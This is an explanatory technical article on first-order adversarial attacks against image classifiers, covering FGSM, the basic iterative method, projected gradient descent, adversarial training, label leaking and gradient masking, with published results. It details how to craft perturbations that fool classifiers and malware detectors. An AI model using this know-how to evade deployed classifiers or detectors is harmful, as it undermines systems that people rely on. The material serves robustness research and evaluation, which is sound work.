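# Projected gradient descent and iterative first-order adversarial attacks

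## The attack as constrained maximisation, and the one-step method of 2014

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In image classification, the alteration can be too slight for a person to see. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard algorithm for finding such alterations. It is iterative because it changes the image in many small steps, and first-order because it takes the direction of each step from the gradient (the first derivatives) of a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Researchers use PGD to measure how well a classifier withstands attack and to generate altered images for training classifiers to resist it.

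The simplest first-order attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Earlier work had found adversarial examples with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that required too much computation for large experiments, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient. PGD later kept FGSM's maximisation problem, its use of gradients and its limit on the size of the change, but took many steps.

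### Logits, loss and the gradient with respect to the input

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

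For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class y, L = −log p_y. Here the loss is 0.17 if the first class is true and 3.17 if the third is.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The gradient it needs is therefore the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per input number and tells how fast the loss rises when that number rises. As TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* explains, the chain rule makes this gradient easy to find. One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass carries the derivatives back through the layers to the pixels. For cross-entropy the result is

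∇ₓL = Σ_k (p_k − 1[k = y]) ∇ₓz_k

where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. A small step along this gradient pushes the true logit down and the wrong logits up, each in proportion to its current probability. When p_y is close to 1 all the coefficients are close to 0, which is one of the weaknesses of cross-entropy as a loss for attacks.

The attacker wants a misclassification, but whether a prediction is right or wrong changes only at the decision boundary. The gradient is zero almost everywhere else, so it gives no direction to follow. The attacker therefore maximises cross-entropy, a differentiable surrogate loss. The match is imperfect because, with ten classes, a loss between ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 10 (about 2.30) can accompany either a right or a wrong prediction. A loss above that range guarantees a wrong prediction, and a loss below it guarantees a right one.

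### The allowed changes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where θ stands for the fixed weights, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. They call it the inner maximisation, because it sits inside a larger training problem. For images with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, S combines two conditions: the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε (epsilon), and x + δ must still be a valid image, with every entry between 0 and 1.

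A norm measures the size of the perturbation δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The inputs within distance ε of x form the perturbation ball. Under L-infinity, this ball is a cube. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so entry i of the attacked image may lie anywhere from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε), and an attack can enforce both conditions by clipping each entry separately.

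Much of the literature tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets ε for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs, its L-infinity limit is 4/255. A change of 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, or about 3% of the range. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 entries by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each entry by only about 2.3/255, but applied to a single entry it can shift that entry by half the brightness range. A robustness figure can therefore be interpreted only if its norm and ε are given.

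Researchers choose these limits so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors picked out the attacked images almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. That objection matters more for deployed systems that can screen their inputs than for whether the classifier itself is stable inside the ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing such a test does not guarantee that a model will hold up under those conditions.

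### The attacker's goal and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the two goals as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where C is the classifier's decision and y* the chosen class. In the targeted case, the attacker lowers the cross-entropy of y* instead of raising that of y. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a targeted attack on ImageNet because the dataset has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

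FGSM and PGD in their plain form are white-box attacks, which means the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Black-box attackers work without this access and may have only the model's answers to their queries, or less. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption, even though few real attackers have the weights of the system they attack, with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is public. If the white-box attack comes near the worst case, robustness to it also implies robustness to black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting for evaluation, because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement.

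### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right for every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can check every perturbation, and for norm balls the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Random sampling is no substitute because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random tries, where a million tries have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

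In practice, evaluators run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. One adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust on an image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. If an attack fools the classifier on 400 of 1,000 test images (counting those it already gets wrong), robust accuracy is at most 60%, and further attacks can lower this bound but not raise it. Certified methods prove a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues note that it is often far below the true value.

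Some attacks give a looser upper bound than others. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

### Deriving the one-step attack

FGSM solves the constrained problem exactly for a simplified loss. Near x, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

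L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ, with g = ∇ₓL(x)

and the only part that depends on the attacker is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … . Under an L-infinity limit each δᵢ may take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This gives the attack as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it:

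x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries (L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity). The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative. Cevher (2023) points out that, for a model with a single output, the derivative of the loss with respect to that output is one number, so the pattern of signs in the step comes from the gradient of the output. Any two losses that rise as the correct score falls therefore give the same step.

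The step can do great damage because many small changes add up. Take a linear score wᵀx on the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, and let m be the mean absolute weight. The worst perturbation moves the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs, which comes to

(8/255) × m × 3,072 ≈ 96m

Changing one average input from black to white moves the score by m, so changing every entry by 3% in the harmful direction moves it by about 96m. If every weight has magnitude m and random noise moves each entry up or down by the same amount, 8/255, the score typically shifts by about 1.7m, some 55 times less, because most of the contributions cancel. The adversarial shift grows in proportion to n only while m stays fixed. If weights shrink like 1/√n as the number of inputs grows, it grows like √n.

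Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas many researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their reasoning was that common building blocks, such as rectified linear units, are designed to behave linearly over wide ranges so that networks are easy to train.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact maximum of the loss within the cube. With labels y of −1 or 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), which rises as y(wᵀx + b) falls. The perturbation −yε·sign(w), which FGSM computes, lowers y(wᵀx + b) by ε times the L1 norm of w, the most that any perturbation in the cube can. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. This ε is a quarter of the pixel range, far above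 8/255, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still easily read them after the perturbation.

Deep networks were almost as vulnerable. At the same ε, a maxout network (a network whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images from MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images from CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1. The researchers had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixel values, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

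The same paper used FGSM for adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs generated afresh against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as minimising over θ the average of the inner maximum, so that the weights improve against the worst perturbation the attack can find. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM images equally. The error rate on FGSM images from MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

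### Where the linear approximation fails

A Taylor expansion is accurate near x, but FGSM uses it to step all the way to the edge of the ball without evaluating the loss in between. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose first-ranked class is correct) at the smallest limit, 2 brightness steps, but accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a limit of 32. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, likewise reports top-1 error of about 63 to 69% over that range. Every smaller ball lies inside the larger ones, so a good search should do better with a larger limit, or at least no worse. That a sixteenfold increase in the limit made almost no difference suggests that the single step overshoots better points.

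Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, examined the line segment from an image to its FGSM version. A network built from rectified linear units is piecewise linear, and their algorithm finds every point on a segment where one linear piece meets the next. The FGSM segment crossed many pieces, and in their comparisons for normally trained networks it tended to cross more than a random segment of the same length. These crossings would matter little if neighbouring pieces had nearly the same slope. But when they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the segment, the average relative error exceeded 250%.

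Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. It does undermine a strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart share one linear region. But Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted logits that were piecewise linear in ε, and in their account a perturbation can fool a network if it has a positive dot product with the gradient and is long enough. FGSM can therefore work even when the tangent plane predicts the loss badly. Finding the maximum loss is harder, and errors in the gradient do affect that search.

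The difference matters most for networks trained against attacks. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost ten more percentage points of accuracy to 20-step PGD than to FGSM, even though FGSM's approximation should suit such networks better, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM images at large ε overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. At small ε, the loss was often linear enough across the ball for FGSM to land close to the points that PGD found, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

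## The basic iterative method of 2016

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes small steps and computes a new gradient after each one, whereas FGSM uses a single gradient. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* as a straightforward extension of FGSM, and some later papers call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

### The algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues work with pixel values that are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε is a number of brightness steps. The attack runs as follows:

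1. Start at the original image, X₀ = X.
2. Compute the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy with respect to the current image.
3. Move every entry one brightness step up or down, following the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every entry so that it lies within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In one line, with step size α = 1:

X_{N+1} = Clip( X_N + α · sign(∇ₓL(X_N, y)) )

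where Clip carries out step 4. With ε = 8, an entry that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255.

Clipping moves each entry to the nearest allowed value, so it is a projection onto the cube of allowed images. BIM is therefore a form of projected gradient descent, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes it that way. The 2017 version of projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point in the ball instead of the original image.

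Kurakin and colleagues set the number of iterations at min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16. They chose the rule heuristically, to let an entry reach the edge of the ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable. An entry needs ε steps to get there, so the rule leaves two spare steps at ε = 8 and never more than four. A step in the wrong direction uses up two spare steps, because another step is needed to undo it, so an entry at ε = 16 can go the wrong way at most twice and still reach its limit. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) instead fixes the number of steps T and sets α = ε/T. The total change then cannot exceed ε even without clipping, but there are no spare steps.

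### A worked example

An example is the loss L = d₁ + d₂ − 4d₁², with both inputs limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. The loss at the starting point (0, 0) is 0, and the gradient at any point is (1 − 8d₁, 1).

At the start the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM jumps to the corner (0.5, 0.5). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1 there. The actual loss is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, no higher than at the start. BIM with four steps of 0.125 goes as follows:

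| Step | d₁ | d₂ | Gradient at this point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | (0, 1) | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | (0, 1) | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | (0, 1) | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5625 |

After the first step, the gradient's first entry is 0, so d₁ stays the same while d₂ keeps rising. The final loss of 0.5625 is the highest in the square. A fifth step would take d₂ to 0.625, and clipping would bring it back to 0.5.

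The steps in this example happen to land exactly on the best value of d₁. With steps of 0.1, d₁ would alternate between 0.1 and 0.2, and once d₂ had reached its limit, the loss would alternate between 0.56 and 0.54. Later attacks shrink their steps to avoid this. The example is also easy because its loss has a single peak. The loss of a deep network can have many peaks, and BIM may end at a low one.

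### A gradient-descent attack from 2013

Repeated gradient steps under a distance limit predate BIM. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that give each input a continuous score and flag it as malicious if the score is positive. Their attacker lowers the score while staying within a distance d_max of the original input. Each iteration scales the gradient to unit length and takes a step of fixed size against it. If the new point is too far from the original, the algorithm projects it onto the boundary of the allowed region. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) calls this procedure projected gradient descent. BIM uses the same loop but with the sign of the gradient and an L-infinity limit, whereas Biggio and colleagues used L1 distance in their experiments. Kurakin and colleagues cite the 2013 paper as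 evidence that classifiers are vulnerable, but not as a source for the algorithm.

The main test was on malware in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them can corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues attributed this to a weakness in the attack. The networks' score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few iterations. Many more attacks succeeded when they added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files. The same problem of uninformative gradients came back in later defences for image classifiers.

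### The iterative least-likely-class method

The targeted attack that Kurakin and colleagues ran on ImageNet is a version of BIM. Each step lowers the cross-entropy of y_LL, the class to which the network gave the lowest probability on the clean image:

X_{N+1} = Clip( X_N − α · sign(∇ₓL(X_N, y_LL)) )

The step size, clipping and number of iterations are the same as in BIM. In the accuracy tests, any wrong answer counted as a success, so the results are directly comparable with those of BIM.

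### Results on Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues tested both iterative attacks and FGSM against Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet images, with ε from 2 to 128. BIM did better than FGSM when ε was below 48, but did not improve at higher values. Under FGSM, accuracy stayed level up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost 0 at ε = 128. This gain means little, because a perturbation that large also makes the image unrecognisable to people. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at small ε.

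*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that a network with standard training had a top-1 accuracy under BIM of 31.4% at ε = 2 and 25.9% at ε = 16. Under the iterative least-likely-class method, accuracy fell from 23.3% to 0.7% between the same two values of ε. Both attacks searched the same ball with the same step size and number of steps, so the true robust accuracy at ε = 16 was at most 0.7%, and BIM had overstated it by at least 25 percentage points. This is surprising because BIM is untargeted and may end in any wrong class, while the least-likely-class method steers towards a single, very unlikely one.

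The weakness does not seem inherent to BIM. Dong and colleagues ran it on an Inception v3 network with ε = 16 and 10 steps, using 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. BIM succeeded on 100% of them and FGSM on 72.3%. BIM also quickly reached 100% in a further test with a step size of 1, as in the 2016 experiments. In those earlier experiments, about a third of the correctly classified images remained correctly classified after the attack. Neither paper explains why nominally the same attack, on the same architecture and with the same limit, gave such different estimates of robustness.

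### Printed images and transfer to other networks

To find out whether adversarial examples survive outside the computer, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without careful control of lighting or angle. Software then cropped the images from the photographs and passed them to the classifier. For each method and each ε they used 102 randomly chosen images, and then another 102 on which the attack had already worked with a confidence of at least 0.8. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after the photograph. The top-1 results for ε = 16 were:

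| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photography reversed the ranking of the attacks, and the least-likely-class method went from the strongest on digital images to the weakest on photographs. On random images, the destruction rates came in the same order at limits of 2, 4 and 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small samples. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing easily destroy. They take the iterative attacks' worse results on preselected images as a sign that these attacks reach high confidence by finely adjusting exact pixel values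 to one another.

A test with simulated changes to 1,000 images gave similar results. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the iterative ones. None of these attacks took the camera into account, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with photographs.

Iterative examples also transferred less well to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues tested examples at ε = 16 that fooled one Inception v3 network on a second, trained from a different random initialisation. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples, 46% of the BIM examples and 13% of the iterative least-likely-class examples. They suggest that iterative methods may overfit to the parameters of a particular network. Poor transfer is a serious drawback for a black-box attacker, but not for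 a white-box measurement of robust accuracy, which concerns only one network.

### Adversarial training and label leaking

The main purpose of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* was to bring adversarial training to ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked versions, which they made with a one-step form of the least-likely-class method. They drew ε at random for each image, up to a maximum of 16, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value. Top-1 accuracy at ε = 16 came out as follows:

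| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the network's vulnerability to the one-step attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It barely improved robustness to the iterative attacks, and under BIM the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

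When the researchers both trained and tested with FGSM, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8, and 87.0% at ε = 16. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when it is attacked without using that label.

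Label leaking disappeared in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterative, presumably because iterative perturbations are more varied. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that Mądry and colleagues found no label leaking in training with PGD either. Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead. They also re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images, and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, which nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak removed.

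Later work casts doubt on whether the effect requires the true label to leak. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) finds it in networks whose training examples did not depend on the true labels, and argues that the effect is a natural result of one-step adversarial training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports it in networks trained with the one-step least-likely-class method, and finds that a random start during training prevented it.

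Tramèr and colleagues offer a broader explanation. Training minimises the loss on whatever images the attack produces, and a network can achieve this either by becoming robust or by acquiring a loss surface so sharply curved around the data that a single gradient points in a poor direction. They tested the adversarially trained Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* on 10,000 images. The one-step least-likely-class attack gave an error rate of 26.6%. Using half of ε for a random step before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one gave 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to the attack although adversarial examples still exist.

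Kurakin and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of training on iterative examples. This required a lot of computation, and the networks did not become robust and lost a significant amount of accuracy on clean inputs. The researchers suggested that robustness to such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

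## Projected gradient descent in 2017 and the claim of a universal first-order adversary

Training on iterative examples had failed for Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet, but in 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that it worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 if the network was large enough and the attack strong enough. They used PGD from a random starting point. They also studied the shape of the loss around individual images and conjectured from the results that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

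### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the data. Mądry and colleagues put the inner maximisation inside that average:

minimise ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and labels y from the data distribution. Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. Three papers from 2015 had already included one for adversarial examples, but Mądry and colleagues point out that the methods in those papers mostly linearised the loss and took a single step, much as FGSM does. In their 2017 paper, they took many steps and examined how well these solved the inner problem.

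The objective is attractive because a low value comes with a guarantee. If the highest loss anywhere in the ball around an image is small enough (below ln 2 for cross-entropy), no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify that image. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, and an attack can only find a lower bound on it, so a low loss under PGD is reassuring only if PGD gets close to that maximum.

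Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way by attacking each image with PGD and then updating the weights using the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this update under conditions that deep networks do not quite meet. Training against k steps of PGD takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or eight times as long for the 7-step attack they used on CIFAR-10.

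### PGD from a random start

For an L-infinity limit ε, a step size α and k steps, the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation from the cube, with each entry uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. Add it to the original image, and clip any pixel that leaves the valid range.
2. Take a BIM step: add α times the sign of the cross-entropy gradient at the current image, then project by clipping.
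3. Repeat step 2 until the attack has taken k steps.
4. If the evaluation uses restarts, repeat the whole run from new random points. The attack succeeds on the image if any of the runs does.

Mądry and colleagues introduced the iteration as a multi-step variant of FGSM and did not claim to have invented it. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, distinguish PGD from BIM only by its random start. The distinction is slight in practice. The code for MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest to attack one of the robust MNIST networks, has a setting that turns the random start on or off.

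The random start matters mainly because it makes restarts useful. BIM is deterministic, so a second run repeats the first. Another run of PGD can take a different path and end at a different maximum, which gives the attacker more chances and lets researchers explore the ball. The random start also avoids taking the first gradient at the original image, where Tramèr and colleagues had found gradients that pointed in poor directions. During training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once each time they used an image, because the next pass through the data would start from a new point anyway.

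### The loss inside the ball

Maximising a function with many peaks in hundreds or thousands of dimensions is intractable in general, so earlier researchers had linearised the loss. Mądry and colleagues investigated how hard the problem was in practice by running PGD from many uniformly random points around the same image, both on networks with standard training and on networks trained against PGD.

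In one set of experiments, they plotted the loss at each iteration for 20 runs around each of several images. The loss rose fairly consistently and soon levelled off, and the runs around an image ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. The type of training affected the loss far more than the starting point did. In the CIFAR-10 example in the 2018 conference version, the scale for the standard network runs to 80, and a cross-entropy of 80 means that the true class has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. On the adversarially trained network, losses stayed around 0.2 to 0.3, so the true class kept about three-quarters of the probability and none of those 20 runs fooled the network.

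In a larger experiment, Mądry and colleagues used five images from each dataset. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off, then plotted a histogram of the final losses. They used a logarithmic scale for the frequencies, so even a few unusual runs should be visible. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers.

To check whether every run had reached the same maximum, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" measured the L2 distance and the angle between each pair of end points. The distances were close to those expected for two random points in the cube, and the angles were close to 90°. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the expected distance between random points is about ε√(2n/3), where n is the number of entries. This is roughly 1.4, which is large for a cube whose longest diagonal is about 3.5.

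The conference version adds a check on the loss along the straight line between two end points, because points that are far apart can still lie on one broad plateau. The loss was highest at the ends and fell by a constant factor in the middle, which means the end points were on different peaks. Even the lowest part of the line had a considerably higher loss than a random point in the ball. PGD thus seems to find many separate peaks of similar height, with fairly high loss between them.

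Some of the successful perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues cannot explain these, because it attributes adversarial examples to a positive dot product. The correlation between perturbation and gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew. When Mądry and colleagues traced the loss from five CIFAR-10 images towards their attacked versions, FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the original, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the cube.

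### The accuracies reported in 2017

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested it with ε = 0.3, using 40 PGD steps of 0.01 for training. White-box attacks gave these accuracies in 2017:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
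| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

With standard training, the same network had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training raised the accuracy under FGSM to 95.6%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high under the strongest version of PGD (10.7%) as under FGSM (4.4%).

For CIFAR-10, they used a wide residual network and an ε of 8 brightness levels. PGD took 7 steps of 2 levels during training, and 20 steps of the same size in the strongest test. The figures from 2017 for three versions of this network were:

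| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Standard training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM after a small random step | 25.1% | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images shows how misleading a weak attack can be. Testing with FGSM alone would have given a robust accuracy of 95.1%, higher than the network's accuracy on clean images, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Adding a random step before FGSM did not reveal the problem either. The random step made FGSM stronger against the standard network but weaker against the PGD-trained one, probably because it used up part of the allowed change in an unhelpful direction.

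A random start can also leave a short PGD run with too few steps. An entry that starts at −8 needs eight steps of 2 to reach +8. If the gradient always has the same sign, about one entry in eight starts too far from the edge it is moving toward to reach it in 7 steps, whereas 20 steps are enough for all of them. This may account for some of the gap between 50.0% and 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues report that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly more than the 20-step attack did.

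Network size also mattered. A narrower CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way had 43.7% accuracy against 20-step PGD, only about two points below the wide one, but its clean accuracy was 79.4% instead of 87.3%. The smallest MNIST networks could learn the task with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they predicted the same class for every image. This supports Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that robustness needs larger models, although Mądry and colleagues tested it on much simpler datasets than ImageNet.

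The 2018 version adds that both the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on their training images under PGD. Mądry and colleagues take this as evidence that the min-max problem is tractable. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy under PGD was below 50% on test images, so the main remaining difficulty was generalising to new images.

### The conjecture

Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order methods. They conjecture that an attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If this is true, they argue, a network that is robust against PGD is also robust against every attack that relies only on first-order information. They accept that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist in the ball, but argue that gradient methods would have difficulty finding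 them, because PGD had not found any from many random starts.

Mądry and colleagues compare the first-order adversary to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. Cryptographers require a cipher to resist any attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the key, but not an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every key. Similarly, a classifier could be secure in practice if its remaining adversarial examples were too hard to find. They limited the attacker to first-order methods because the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems was still poorly understood, while nearly all optimisation in the field used gradients.

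The analogy is imperfect because a polynomial bound limits how much an attacker can compute, whereas a restriction to gradients limits what information the attacker can use. An attacker who could compute unlimited gradients could search the whole ball finely enough to find the isolated maxima too. The conjecture is therefore plausible only with some limit on computation, which Mądry and colleagues do not specify.

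Besides the loss experiments, they cite the robustness of their networks to other attacks. The most relevant of these maximised a margin loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner, which directly compares the logits of the correct and incorrect classes. It did slightly worse than PGD with cross-entropy, leaving accuracy at 94.0% on MNIST after 40 steps and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30. A targeted attack did slightly better on MNIST, with 92.7% after 40 steps against 93.2% for ordinary PGD. Attacks transferred from other networks were much weaker, and the strongest left accuracy at 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. These results fit the conjecture, but the gradient attacks tested were all closely related to PGD.

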